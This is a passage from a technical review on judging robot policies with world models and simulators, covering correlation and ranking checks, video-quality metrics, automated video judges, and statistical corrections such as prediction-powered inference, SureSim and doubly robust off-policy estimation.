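Agreement with real results can also get worse when engineers make a world model run faster. Many video models turn random noise into an image over a series of sampling steps, and using fewer steps saves computation. Cutting the steps from 50 to 4 made PrimeSim about nine times as fast. In Scardecchia and Yang's test, cutting them from ten to two lowered the correlation with real success from about 0.5 to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three world models that used ordinary image compression.

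Scardecchia and Yang trained the compression in their other two models either to make the next frame's embedding easier to predict or to make the robot's action recoverable from two successive embeddings. These models kept correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 with two steps. With ten steps, their correlations were 0.57 and 0.62, and those of the other models were 0.49 to 0.57. The standard errors were between 0.07 and 0.10, so the advantage is clear only with two steps. Anyone who speeds up a world model should therefore check its scores again at the new setting.

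### Agreement within a single task

Pooling results from several tasks can hide a failure to rank policies. Suppose two policies attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, policy A | 90% | 80% |
| Easy task, policy B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, policy A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, policy B | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.96 only because the world model gives higher scores on the easier task. Within each task, it scores the worse policy higher.

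Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing five policies within each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. They ran each policy 50 times per task. The best of the seven world models had an average correlation of 0.60. Four others had averages between 0.04 and 0.26, and two had negative correlations, which means they tended to give worse policies higher scores.

Chance cannot explain these low figures. When Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator again from the same starting scenes, the success rates from the two runs had an average correlation of 0.94, which shows how much agreement a perfect copy of the simulator could achieve.

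The results also suggest that a world model can generate physically plausible videos and still score policies poorly. GE-Sim 2.0 showed implausible interactions in only 7.5 per cent of Li and colleagues' altered sequences, but its correlation in RoboTwin was 0.26. The two tests used different robots and tasks, so the comparison is indirect.

### Matching success rates with the wrong failures

Even when a policy's success rate in a world model matches its rate in the simulator, the policy may fail in different ways. Zhang and colleagues had experts divide failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The frequencies of these errors in the seven world models were off by 16 to 34 points on average, compared with a 6-point difference between two runs of the simulator.

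The world models were also poor at showing where in a task each policy tends to fail. The model with the highest correlation for success, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage of failure, compared with 0.90 for a rerun of the simulator. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In one world model, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

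Zhang and colleagues tested whether world models could detect when a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. They looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured success again with new runs so that a lucky first measurement would not exaggerate the difference. In one case, turning a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees away from its original position cut a policy's success from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

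Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the seven world models understated the size of the change in 95 per cent of their predictions. A team that used these models to test robustness would overestimate how well its policies tolerate changes.

### What a small set of policies can prove

A high correlation over a few policies is weak evidence. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r over K policies is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3). With four policies and r = 0.95, z is 1.83 and its standard error is 1, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from −0.13 to 3.79. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 1.00.

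| Policies | Observed correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −0.13 to 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 6 (HF-WM) | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| 8 (PrimeSim) | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| 18 (PlayWorld) | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

A perfect ranking is also less impressive when there are few policies to rank. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. PrimeSim's perfect ranking of eight policies is very unlikely to be luck, because eight policies have 40,320 possible orders.

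The intervals assume that the policies are independent draws from the same population as those the world model will later score. PrimeSim's eight were all versions of the same policy, so the result is weak evidence about policies with a different design. The calculation also assumes that the rates are roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful for a handful of percentages, so the intervals are only approximate.

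The measured real success rates are also uncertain, especially with only 20 real trials per policy, as in the PlayWorld test. This limits the correlation that even a perfect world model could reach. Suppose the true success rates average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy, a perfect world model would reach a correlation of about 0.9, so PlayWorld's 0.877 may be close to the highest possible. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the limit would be about 0.24. A low correlation among similar policies may therefore be due to too few trials rather than a poor world model.

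Small gaps between predicted and real success rates also need careful interpretation. If a policy succeeds about half the time, its success rates in two separate sets of 90 real trials will differ by about 6 points on average. HF-WM's mean gap was only 2.4 points, which was possible because Tu and colleagues replayed the actions from the same trials. If a policy had been lucky in those trials, the real and predicted rates would both be too high. The small gap shows that HF-WM reproduced those trials well, but not that its predicted rate is within 2.4 points of the policy's true success rate.

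### Ranking policies and estimating their success

A team that has trained ten versions of a policy but can test only two on the real robot needs a ranking. A world model can score every version 20 points too low, as Model 1 does in the example, and still rank them correctly. The Gemini Robotics Team's video simulator ranked eight policies accurately although its success rates were too low. But the ranking has to be right among the best policies, so the team should check separately how well the model's scores agree with real results for those policies. It should also run real trials when scores differ by only a few points.

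A team deciding whether a robot is ready for customers needs the success rate itself. If the requirement is 90 per cent, a team relying on Model 1 would reject a policy that really succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Invented successes are more dangerous here because they could lead the team to release a policy that doesn't meet the requirement. The team can correct a steady bias fairly easily with some real trials, but a bias that varies from policy to policy is much harder to correct.

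Deciding whether an improvement is worthwhile requires knowing the difference between the two policies' success rates. A world model that shifts both rates by the same amount preserves this difference, but one that compresses the scale shrinks it. For example, a model that turns real rates of 50 and 80 per cent into 55 and 65 ranks the policies correctly but makes a 30-point improvement look like 10 points.

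To learn what to repair or which conditions to avoid, a team needs the world model to reproduce the failures themselves. None of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested did this reliably. For now, engineers can use a world model to identify where a policy might fail, but they should confirm the cause in real trials or a trusted simulator before changing the policy.

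## Choosing cheap measurements that identify a good evaluator

The surest way to test whether a world model can evaluate policies is to compare its scores with results from real robot trials, but that uses up the robot time the model was meant to save. Developers choosing among many world models, or among checkpoints of one, therefore rely on faster measurements, such as image sharpness or an automated rating of the physics. Like prediction loss, these measurements can improve without the model getting any better at scoring policies.

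### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues sort the measurements researchers use into eight levels by how directly they bear on decisions. The example in this table is a world model of a robot that has to lift a cup.

| Level | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | The video looks real | Whether it shows the same smooth grasp whatever the robot does |
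| 1. Match with recordings | The model reproduces what followed a recorded grasp | What would follow a different grasp |
| 2. Match with the instruction | The arm reaches for the cup and not the plate | Whether the grip would hold |
| 3. Physical plausibility | The cup doesn't float or pass through the fingers | Whether these actions would lead to this event |
| 4. Response to actions | A grasp 3 cm too far left misses the cup | Whether the model gets the result of the whole task right |
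| 5. Outcome | The predicted success rate is about right | Whether it can separate two similar policies |
| 6. Policy ranking | The model puts existing policies in the right order | How it scores policies trained inside it |
| 7. Planning and training | The robot improves when it uses the model | Whether the model or the rest of the system deserves the credit |

Levels 0 to 3 are easy to measure because they need only recordings and generated videos. Levels 4 and above require finding out what happens after actions that the recordings may not contain. Level 6 tests an evaluator directly, and the practical problem is to find an easier measurement that predicts the result of that test.

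A model doesn't have to pass the levels in order. For example, a model that predicts embeddings produces no images to rate at level 0, but it may still plan well. Yu and colleagues also warn against averaging scores across levels. They imagine one model that produces excellent video but shows a default grasp regardless of the command, and another whose video has visible flaws but correctly predicts whether the gripper makes contact. An average dominated by video metrics would rank the first model higher.

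### Video quality and usefulness

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested whether a world model's video quality predicts its usefulness. They scored 14 world models on 16 video metrics and averaged the results for each model. Across models, this average had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the models' synthetic data, and only 0.360 with the success of plans derived from the models' predictions.

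The last two figures are uncertain because Shang and colleagues ran the task tests on only six models. The 95 per cent interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The models also differed little in planning, so there was little for any metric to predict. On one of the two tasks, ringing a bell, five of the six models succeeded between 19 and 21 per cent of the time. The study therefore shows that people like the videos that score well on the metrics, but it can't establish how weakly video quality is related to planning.

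Shang and colleagues tested two models as policy evaluators, using five policies. Ctrl-World's success rates correlated strongly with the simulator's, and Cosmos-Predict 2.5's correlated less well. Both models overestimated success. Cosmos produced sharper images (image-quality score 0.45 against 0.35), but Ctrl-World reproduced the arm's path more accurately (trajectory score 0.48 against 0.29). Choosing by sharpness would therefore have selected the worse evaluator, though two models are too few to show that this holds generally.

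A similar reversal occurred with touch. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended three world models to predict touch-sensor readings. On a standard measure of similarity to the true readings, Genie Envisioner scored 0.456 and Vidar 0.278, but the robot inserted a plug in 70 per cent of trials with Vidar and in none with Genie Envisioner. The measure still identified the best of the three models, Wan 2.2, which scored 0.746 and enabled the robot to insert the plug in every trial.

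*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) describes a stricter test that turns a generated video into robot actions and runs them in a physics simulator. For videos of robots, a second network infers the joint movements between frames. For videos of human hands, software tracks the fingers and converts their positions into gripper movements.

The same videos had received almost equal, near-perfect scores on a benchmark of visual plausibility. When the simulated robot carried out the movements in them, average success over eight tasks was 5 per cent for Wan 2.2, 10 per cent for Veo 3.1 and 22.5 per cent for Wan 2.6. In one video, an object rose although the fingers only touched it. When the simulated gripper repeated the movement, it did not lift the object.

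Both steps of this procedure were checked on real trials. Replaying 70 successful and 70 failed trials in the simulator reproduced every outcome. When actions were extracted from real videos of successful trials and replayed, they succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time for robots and 97.1 per cent for hands. Extraction probably works less well on generated videos with distorted robot arms, so some failures may come from the extraction step.

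However, a model can do well on this test and still be a poor evaluator. The world model receives an instruction such as "put the object in the drawer" and has to show the task being completed. A model that always showed the task performed flawlessly would do very well, but it would be useless for scoring policies because it would never show a policy failing.

### Matching real outcomes

WMBench compares generated outcomes with real ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, built it from 2,989 recordings of eight manipulation tasks, about half from human operators and half from robot policies. They also ran a public competition and sampled 324,000 short generated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams. A full episode chains together 20 to 30 segments, so these make up between about 11,000 and 16,000 episodes. Three people independently gave each episode a score from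 0 to 3:

| Score | Same outcome as the real trial? | Fidelity of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | high |
| 2 | yes | low |
| 1 | no | high |
| 0 | no | low |

Ma and colleagues then calculated how well automatic metrics predicted this score across the competition entries:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | whether objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
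| Perspective | whether sizes, light and overlaps look right in three dimensions | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | whether the action, object and task state match the instruction | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | whether descriptions of the generated and real videos agree | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | whether contact and forces look realistic | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | whether surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
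| Background consistency | whether the scene stays stable | −0.45 |

The last two have the wrong sign, so entries that did better on them tended to be worse evaluators. Ma and colleagues attribute this to frozen video. If a model repeats the first frame for the whole episode, the background and textures are perfectly stable, but the robot never moves, so the video cannot show whether the policy succeeds.

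This explanation is incomplete. Ma and colleagues had adjusted both metrics to penalise videos with little motion, so frozen video could be the cause only if the penalty was too weak. Subject consistency compares each frame with the first and previous frames, so a frozen video should score well on it too, yet subject consistency was the best predictor of all.

A misleading metric can affect decisions based on an average that includes it. Ma and colleagues compared mixtures of training data using an average of seven metrics, including photometric consistency. Adding internet and physics videos to their robot data gave the best average, mainly because photometric consistency rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The average of the other six metrics fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, so the robot data alone score best when photometric consistency is excluded.

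### What the outcome score rewards

Ma and colleagues conclude that a good evaluator depends more on long rollouts that follow the robot's actions than on short-term realism. Yet of their groups of metrics, visual fidelity had the highest average correlation with their score, at 0.78, compared with 0.71 for geometry and 0.59 for semantics.

Part of the reason is that the score itself rewards fidelity. It can be written as

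Score = 2 × (1 if the outcome is correct) + (1 if fidelity is high)

Suppose one world model gets 60 per cent of outcomes right and always produces clean video, while another gets 90 per cent right but its video is always flawed. With two points for a correct outcome and one for fidelity, the first averages 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 and the second 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the worse evaluator gets the higher score. The fidelity point also reflects how closely the arm follows the real one, but a metric of picture quality would correlate with this score even if it had no relation to the outcomes. Correlating the metrics with correct outcomes alone would remove the problem.

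The emphasis on long rollouts has better support. Ma and colleagues used FID, a distance for which lower is better, to compare generated images with real ones over 40 seconds. Among five general video models, Stable Video Diffusion had the best FID for the first 8 seconds (143) and the worst for the last 8 (419), so a short test would have ranked it first. This result shows that short tests are misleading about long-term image quality, but because FID also measures appearance, it doesn't show that they are misleading about policies.

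Most of the paper's evidence for its own model, GigaWorld-1, is similarly indirect. The headline improvement of 14.9 per cent over Wan 2.2 is in an average of six automatic metrics, including semantic alignment, with its correlation of 0.11. The improvement over the strongest rival, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, is 11.6 per cent. In a more direct test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real robot's than those of three competition models, which often overestimated success. GigaAI, the company behind the work, develops robot policies and world models and already uses GigaWorld-1 to test its own policies, so a comparison by an outside group would be valuable.

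### Testing the response to actions

Level 4 tests are a promising compromise because they check something an evaluator must get right and need far fewer trials than a full comparison of policies. The simplest test swaps the action. An engineer runs the world model twice from the same image, once with the gripper closing on the cup and once with it closing beside the cup. The cup should rise only in the first video.

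A test of whether a model's predictions change with its instructions must also check that the changes are correct. WorldArena's "action following" metric gives a model three different instructions from one starting image and measures how much the resulting videos differ, so a model that changed the scene at random would score well. Ctrl-World, the better of the two policy evaluators, scored 0.021, one of the lowest scores among the 14 models. The highest was 0.142.

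Yu and colleagues recommend branching, which means carrying out several actions from the same starting state, both in reality and in the model. Suppose three pushes really move a block by 2, 5 and 9 centimetres, and the model predicts 3, 8 and 7. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its ordering accuracy is 0.67. It also underestimates the strongest push, predicting 7 centimetres instead of 9. Branching in a simulator only requires restoring a saved state, but on a real robot someone has to put the objects back in the same place before each push.

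Testing a predictor on an action and its reverse needs no new trials. If the gripper moves 10 centimetres right and then 10 centimetres back without touching anything, the last predicted image should match the first. This test isn't enough by itself, because a video in which nothing moves passes it perfectly. It also doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as knocking over a cup, which should stay down when the arm moves back.

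Another option is to infer the actions from a world model's predictions. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes a test that searches for the actions that best explain the predicted changes and measures how far they are from the true actions. If the predictions don't depend on the actions, every candidate explains the predictions equally well and the search cannot recover the right one. But success shows only that the predictions contain information about the actions. A model could predict a robot arm's movement accurately and still be wrong about whether a cup moves with it.

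Engineers can also test an evaluator on versions of a policy that they have deliberately made worse. *WorldGym* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added random noise to a robot policy's actions. The world model greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions succeeded, but it still ranked them correctly. Adding noise is an easy way to produce policies whose true ranking is known, though it may cause different failures from those of a policy that is weak for other reasons.

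When a second network turns the world model's predictions into actions, a further check is whether that network uses the predictions. If it doesn't, the robot's success is no evidence about the world model. Jin and colleagues gave their network the true future images instead of predicted ones, and the robot adjusted a bottle successfully in 66 per cent of trials. Success fell to 32 per cent when they removed the images and to 33 per cent when they shuffled them.

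### Pass marks

For tabletop tasks that a robot either completes or fails, Yu and colleagues suggest three pass marks:

- The model must order the effects of actions correctly at least 70 per cent of the time.
- Its predicted probabilities of success must have a calibration error of at most 0.15. This is the average difference between the predicted probability and how often success really occurs.
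- It must put at least 75 per cent of pairs of policies in the right order.

A model that misses any of these gets an overall score of zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of its results at levels 4 to 7, with level 7 weighted at 40 per cent and the others at 20 per cent each. Realistic video does not add to the score, so it cannot make up for a failure to respond to actions.

Yu and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative, not derived from theory, and that developers should set their own before testing. The calibration threshold would be too loose for some uses. A model that predicted 90 per cent success whenever the true rate was 75 per cent would just pass, but a team relying on that prediction might release a robot that wasn't ready.

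The ranking mark is also easy to pass by luck when there are few policies. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest using at least three to five policies of clearly different strength. Five policies make ten pairs, and the model must put at least eight of them in the right order to pass. A random ranking does this 12 per cent of the time.

### Automated judges of success

The vision-language models that often judge simulated runs are more reliable on some questions than on others. Three of the WMBench metrics came from a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL. Its ratings of perspective and instruction following were among the best predictors of the human score, but its ratings of contact and forces were useless for predicting it. The model apparently recognises the right object and a sensible scene more reliably than a grasp that would slip.

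Faults in the video cause further errors. If a cup briefly vanishes and reappears on its shelf, a judge that only answers yes or no may count the attempt as a success. *RoboWorld* (2026) instead proposes a judge that tracks progress through the task, which should make a missing step easier to notice.

For WMBench, Ma and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL on human scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8 per cent of the time and was within one point 99.2 per cent of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement.

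Exact agreement can be high simply because most videos have the same score. If people gave 85 of 100 videos a 2, a judge that always answered 2 would agree with them 85 per cent of the time without looking at any video. Weighted kappa, which Ma and colleagues also report, corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (mean squared disagreement)/(mean squared disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for a judge that always answers 2 and 1 for a perfect judge. The WMBench judge scored 0.73, which shows real skill but is too low to call "near-perfect."

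The published figures also suggest that the scores were bunched together. The judge's mean squared disagreement was 0.147, so a kappa of 0.73 implies that the disagreement expected by chance was about 0.555. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 if the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 3. Most videos must therefore have had the same score or one of two neighbouring scores, so the judge could easily be within one point.

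A one-point error can also matter a great deal, because confusing a 2 with a 1 reverses the verdict on whether the world model predicted the right outcome. Confusing a 3 with a 2 is only a disagreement about fidelity. About 11 per cent of the judge's scores were off by one point, and both kinds of error count equally in the overall agreement figure.

Before using such a judge, a team should test it on videos from the team's own world model, since a new model may produce faults that were not in the judge's training data. The team can label a few hundred videos by hand, include plenty of failures that look like successes, and report separately how often the judge accepts a failure and how often it rejects a success.

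## Correcting predicted scores with a few real trials

A team can get a valid estimate of a policy's success rate from a biased evaluator by also measuring the bias. The team runs the policy in the evaluator in many situations, repeats a random few of them on the real robot, and uses the differences between the real and predicted results to correct the predicted average. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to machine-learning predictions and to quantities other than averages.

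### The corrected estimate

A paired trial is one test situation run both in reality and in the evaluator. Let Yᵢ be the real outcome of paired trial i, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let fᵢ be the predicted outcome. With n paired trials and N further situations run only in the evaluator, the prediction-powered estimate is

Estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average predicted score over the N further situations. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the real score minus the predicted score, averaged over the paired trials.

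The estimate is unbiased because the evaluator's average score cancels out. Suppose the true success rate is μ and the evaluator's average score over all possible situations is m. The first term is m on average and the second is μ − m, so their sum is μ on average. This holds for any evaluator, including one that produces scores at random. A bad evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The argument requires that both sets of situations are random samples from the same population, and that nobody used the paired outcomes to build the evaluator.

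*Physical AI* (2026) points out that when a world model supplies the predictions, errors can come from the model or from the judge that scores its videos. The correction accounts for both sources of error if people label the real outcomes correctly.

The two terms come from separate situations, so their variances add:

Variance = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

### Twenty real trials and a thousand simulated ones

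Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs and in 11 of 20 real trials. The table compares two simulators that give different results for the situations in those 20 trials.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated successes in the 20 situations | 15 | 13 |
| Pairs that disagree | 6 | 2 |
| Average real-minus-predicted difference | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.60 | 0.70 |
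| Standard error | 0.115 | 0.068 |
| Standard error of the real trials alone | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Simulator 1 wrongly predicted success five times and wrongly predicted failure once, so the average difference is (1 − 5)/20 = −0.20 and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The average squared difference is 6/20 = 0.30, which gives a variance of 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The standard error is √(0.26/20 + 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.115. The real trials alone have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/20) ≈ 0.111, so the thousand simulated runs did not improve precision.

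With Simulator 2, the variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, and the standard error falls to 0.068. It would take about 53 real trials to be as precise without the simulator. The estimate is well above the 0.55 from the real trials. Simulator 2 succeeded in 65 per cent of the paired situations and 80 per cent of the others, which suggests that the 20 paired situations happened to be unusually hard, and the estimate allows for this.

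Even unlimited simulated runs would lower the standard error for Simulator 2 only slightly, to 0.067, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 pairs.

### When the correction beats real trials alone

If simulated runs are plentiful, the correction improves precision when

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y)

Equivalently, the correlation between real and predicted outcomes must exceed σ_f/(2σ_Y), where σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the predicted and real outcomes. If these are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Simulator 1 has a correlation of 0.41, below its threshold of 0.44, while Simulator 2 has a correlation of 0.81, above its threshold of 0.48.

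This correlation is across trials of a single policy. The high correlations reported for world models such as PrimeSim are across policies, so they don't show that this condition holds. A world model can rank policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which trials a given policy will fail.

Some simulators fail the condition. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, real and simulated outcomes agreed in 56 to 91 per cent of paired episodes, depending on the policy. Simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. For the policy with the lowest agreement, the outcomes differed in 44 per cent of pairs, so the variance of the differences must be at least 0.44 − 0.31² ≈ 0.34. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome can't exceed 0.25, so the correction would give a less precise estimate than the real trials alone.

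The team can avoid this loss by multiplying every prediction by a weight, where 0 ignores the simulator and 1 gives the original estimate. The best weight is close to the covariance of real and predicted outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions. For Simulator 1, it is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.102, slightly lower than with the real trials alone. *PPI++* (2023) uses such a weight to adapt to the quality of the predictions. With only 20 pairs, however, the team has little data for estimating the weight.

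### SureSim on a real robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to robot policy evaluation, using a method called SureSim. The paper uses a conventional physics simulator, but the statistics would be the same for a learned world model.

They tested two policies that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. One was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise, trained on 200 demonstrations with a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single image and placed it in the simulator in the same position as the real one. The additional simulated trials used more than 2,100 objects from an existing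 library. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

Real trials from the same starting position can end differently, which makes individual outcomes hard to predict. The team therefore ran 20 simulated trials for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time, and averaged the scores. Suppose success is a coin toss in both reality and simulation. The result of a single simulated run then differs from the real one half the time, and the variance of the difference is 0.5, twice that of the real outcome. Averaging 20 runs reduces the variance to about 0.26, so the simulator adds little error to the estimate, although it still can't improve it.

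The usual 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is unreliable with so few trials. If all 20 pairs agreed, the interval would be calculated as if the simulator were perfect, but a simulator that disagrees with reality 10 per cent of the time would still match all 20 real trials 12 per cent of the time. SureSim instead uses a method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that is valid for any sample size, as long as the scores have a known minimum and maximum.

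The method tests each possible success rate for a policy with an imaginary bet. To test a rate of 80 per cent, a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.8 after each failure and by 0.8 after each success. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 10 per cent. Six failures in ten trials multiply the money by 1.8⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 13.9, which rules out a success rate of 80 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The interval consists of all the rates that the bets have not ruled out.

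Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials and 90 per cent confidence:

| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same situations | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
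| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated evaluations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.160, so the 60 paired trials gave about the same precision as 80 real trials would have without simulation. Based on the variances alone, the simulated evaluations should have reduced the number of real trials needed by nearly half. The reduction was probably smaller because an interval that is valid for small samples has to allow for large differences that may not appear in the sample.

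In the last column, the simulator's average was only 5 points too low, a smaller error than for the diffusion policy, but the simulations didn't help at all. The policy almost always succeeded, so its results varied little, and the simulator didn't predict the variation there was. The team could have seen this from the two variances before running thousands of simulations.

They also tested the method behind *Sim2Val*, which weights the simulated results by their estimated usefulness. On artificial data with a known average, the method's intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's, but in those cases they contained the true average less often than they should have.

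### Learned evaluators and unpaired data

Badithela and colleagues left learned world models to future work. *PiL-World* (2026) collects the kind of data their method needs, by starting real and imagined runs from the same observation and instruction. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, apply a similar correction to a learned world model, but they use it to compare two policies:

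Corrected gap = predicted gap + average of (D_A − D_B)

Here D is the real return minus the predicted return for policy A or B in a test run. If the model overstates both policies' returns by the same amount, the errors cancel. Ariq and Ahmad evaluated 45 policies on each of two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, using a conventional simulator in place of the real world.

The world model ranked the policies well, but the corrected gaps were too uncertain to settle many comparisons. Even with 64 real episodes, the largest budget, the intervals identified the best policy in only 13.2 per cent of selections on the cheetah task and in none on the walking task. Starting both policies from the same state was supposed to make the model's errors for them more alike, but the average correlation between those errors was only 0.007 and 0.090 on the two tasks. Over 500 steps, the policies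 reached different states, where the model made different mistakes. On the walking task, the corrected scores led to better choices than real trials alone with a budget of 16 or 32 episodes, but worse choices with 64.

Pairing also takes a lot of work, because someone has to reproduce each real scene in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to predict outcomes from information that is easy to collect. For a block-stacking robot, this was an image of the starting scene. The team trained the network on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 real ones. They then photographed another 200 real arrangements without running the robot, and used the network's predictions for these as the first term of the estimate.

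A network tends to fit its training data too well, so the same real trials can't safely be used both to train it and to measure its errors. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the trials into groups and predict each group with a network trained on the others. They follow Zrnic and Candès (2023), who found in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that this approach is more precise than setting aside some of the data for training.

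They also train the network to minimise the variance of the differences between real and predicted scores, rather than the mean squared error, which penalises a constant bias that the correction removes anyway. In a driving test that used closed-loop simulation in place of reality, their method cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4 per cent. With that reduction, 200 evaluations are as informative as about 325 without the method.

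*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to choose the gambler's stakes. Before each real trial, the method combines the predictions of several simulators, giving more weight to those that fitted earlier outcomes. Only real outcomes change the gambler's money, so the interval is valid even if the simulators are poor, though bad predictions widen it. Testers can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough, whereas ordinary intervals require them to fix the number of trials in advance. In synthetic and robot tests, the intervals were on average 51.6 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods. The comparison excluded SureSim because most of the tests had no paired data.

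### Estimating return from another policy's data

All these methods require some real trials of the new policy. In medicine, for example, even a few may be too risky, and the only data may come from an older policy. Off-policy evaluation uses such data to estimate the new policy's return. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two basic approaches. One is to learn a model from the data and calculate the new policy's return in it, but the resulting bias is hard to measure. The other is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

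Importance-sampling estimate = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H × (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H)

ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ)/π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The team averages this over all recorded runs. H is the number of steps, and ρₜ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The estimate is unbiased if the team knows these probabilities and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

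Importance sampling becomes unreliable over long runs. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random at each step, and the new policy always picks the second. Over ten steps, about one in 1,024 recorded runs matches the new policy. That run gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero, so the estimate depends on a few runs.

The doubly robust estimator adds a learned model to reduce this variance. For a single decision, it is

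Doubly robust estimate = V̂(s) + ρ(r − R̂(s, a))

R̂ is the model's predicted reward for an action, and V̂ is the average of R̂ over the actions the new policy would take. As in prediction-powered inference, the estimate is a prediction plus a correction from real data, but the correction is weighted because the data come from a different policy.

Suppose the old policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and the new policy always chooses B, which gives a reward of 10. The weight is 0 if the recorded action is A and 2 if it is B.

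| Model's prediction for B | Estimate from a record of A | Estimate from a record of B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (importance sampling) | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| −10 | −10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The average is correct in every row, so the model affects only the variance. A good model reduces it greatly, but a bad one can make the estimate less precise than importance sampling. For longer runs, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end:

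Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Q̂ is the predicted return from taking action aₜ and then following the new policy. The weights still multiply over the run, so the estimate can still have high variance on long runs. Even a perfect Q̂ removes only the variance from the old policy's random action choices, not the variance from random rewards and transitions.

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because, when the team also has to estimate the action probabilities, it is correct with enough data if either those probabilities or the model is right. It can be biased if both are wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that these probabilities may not be available at all for a complete driving system.

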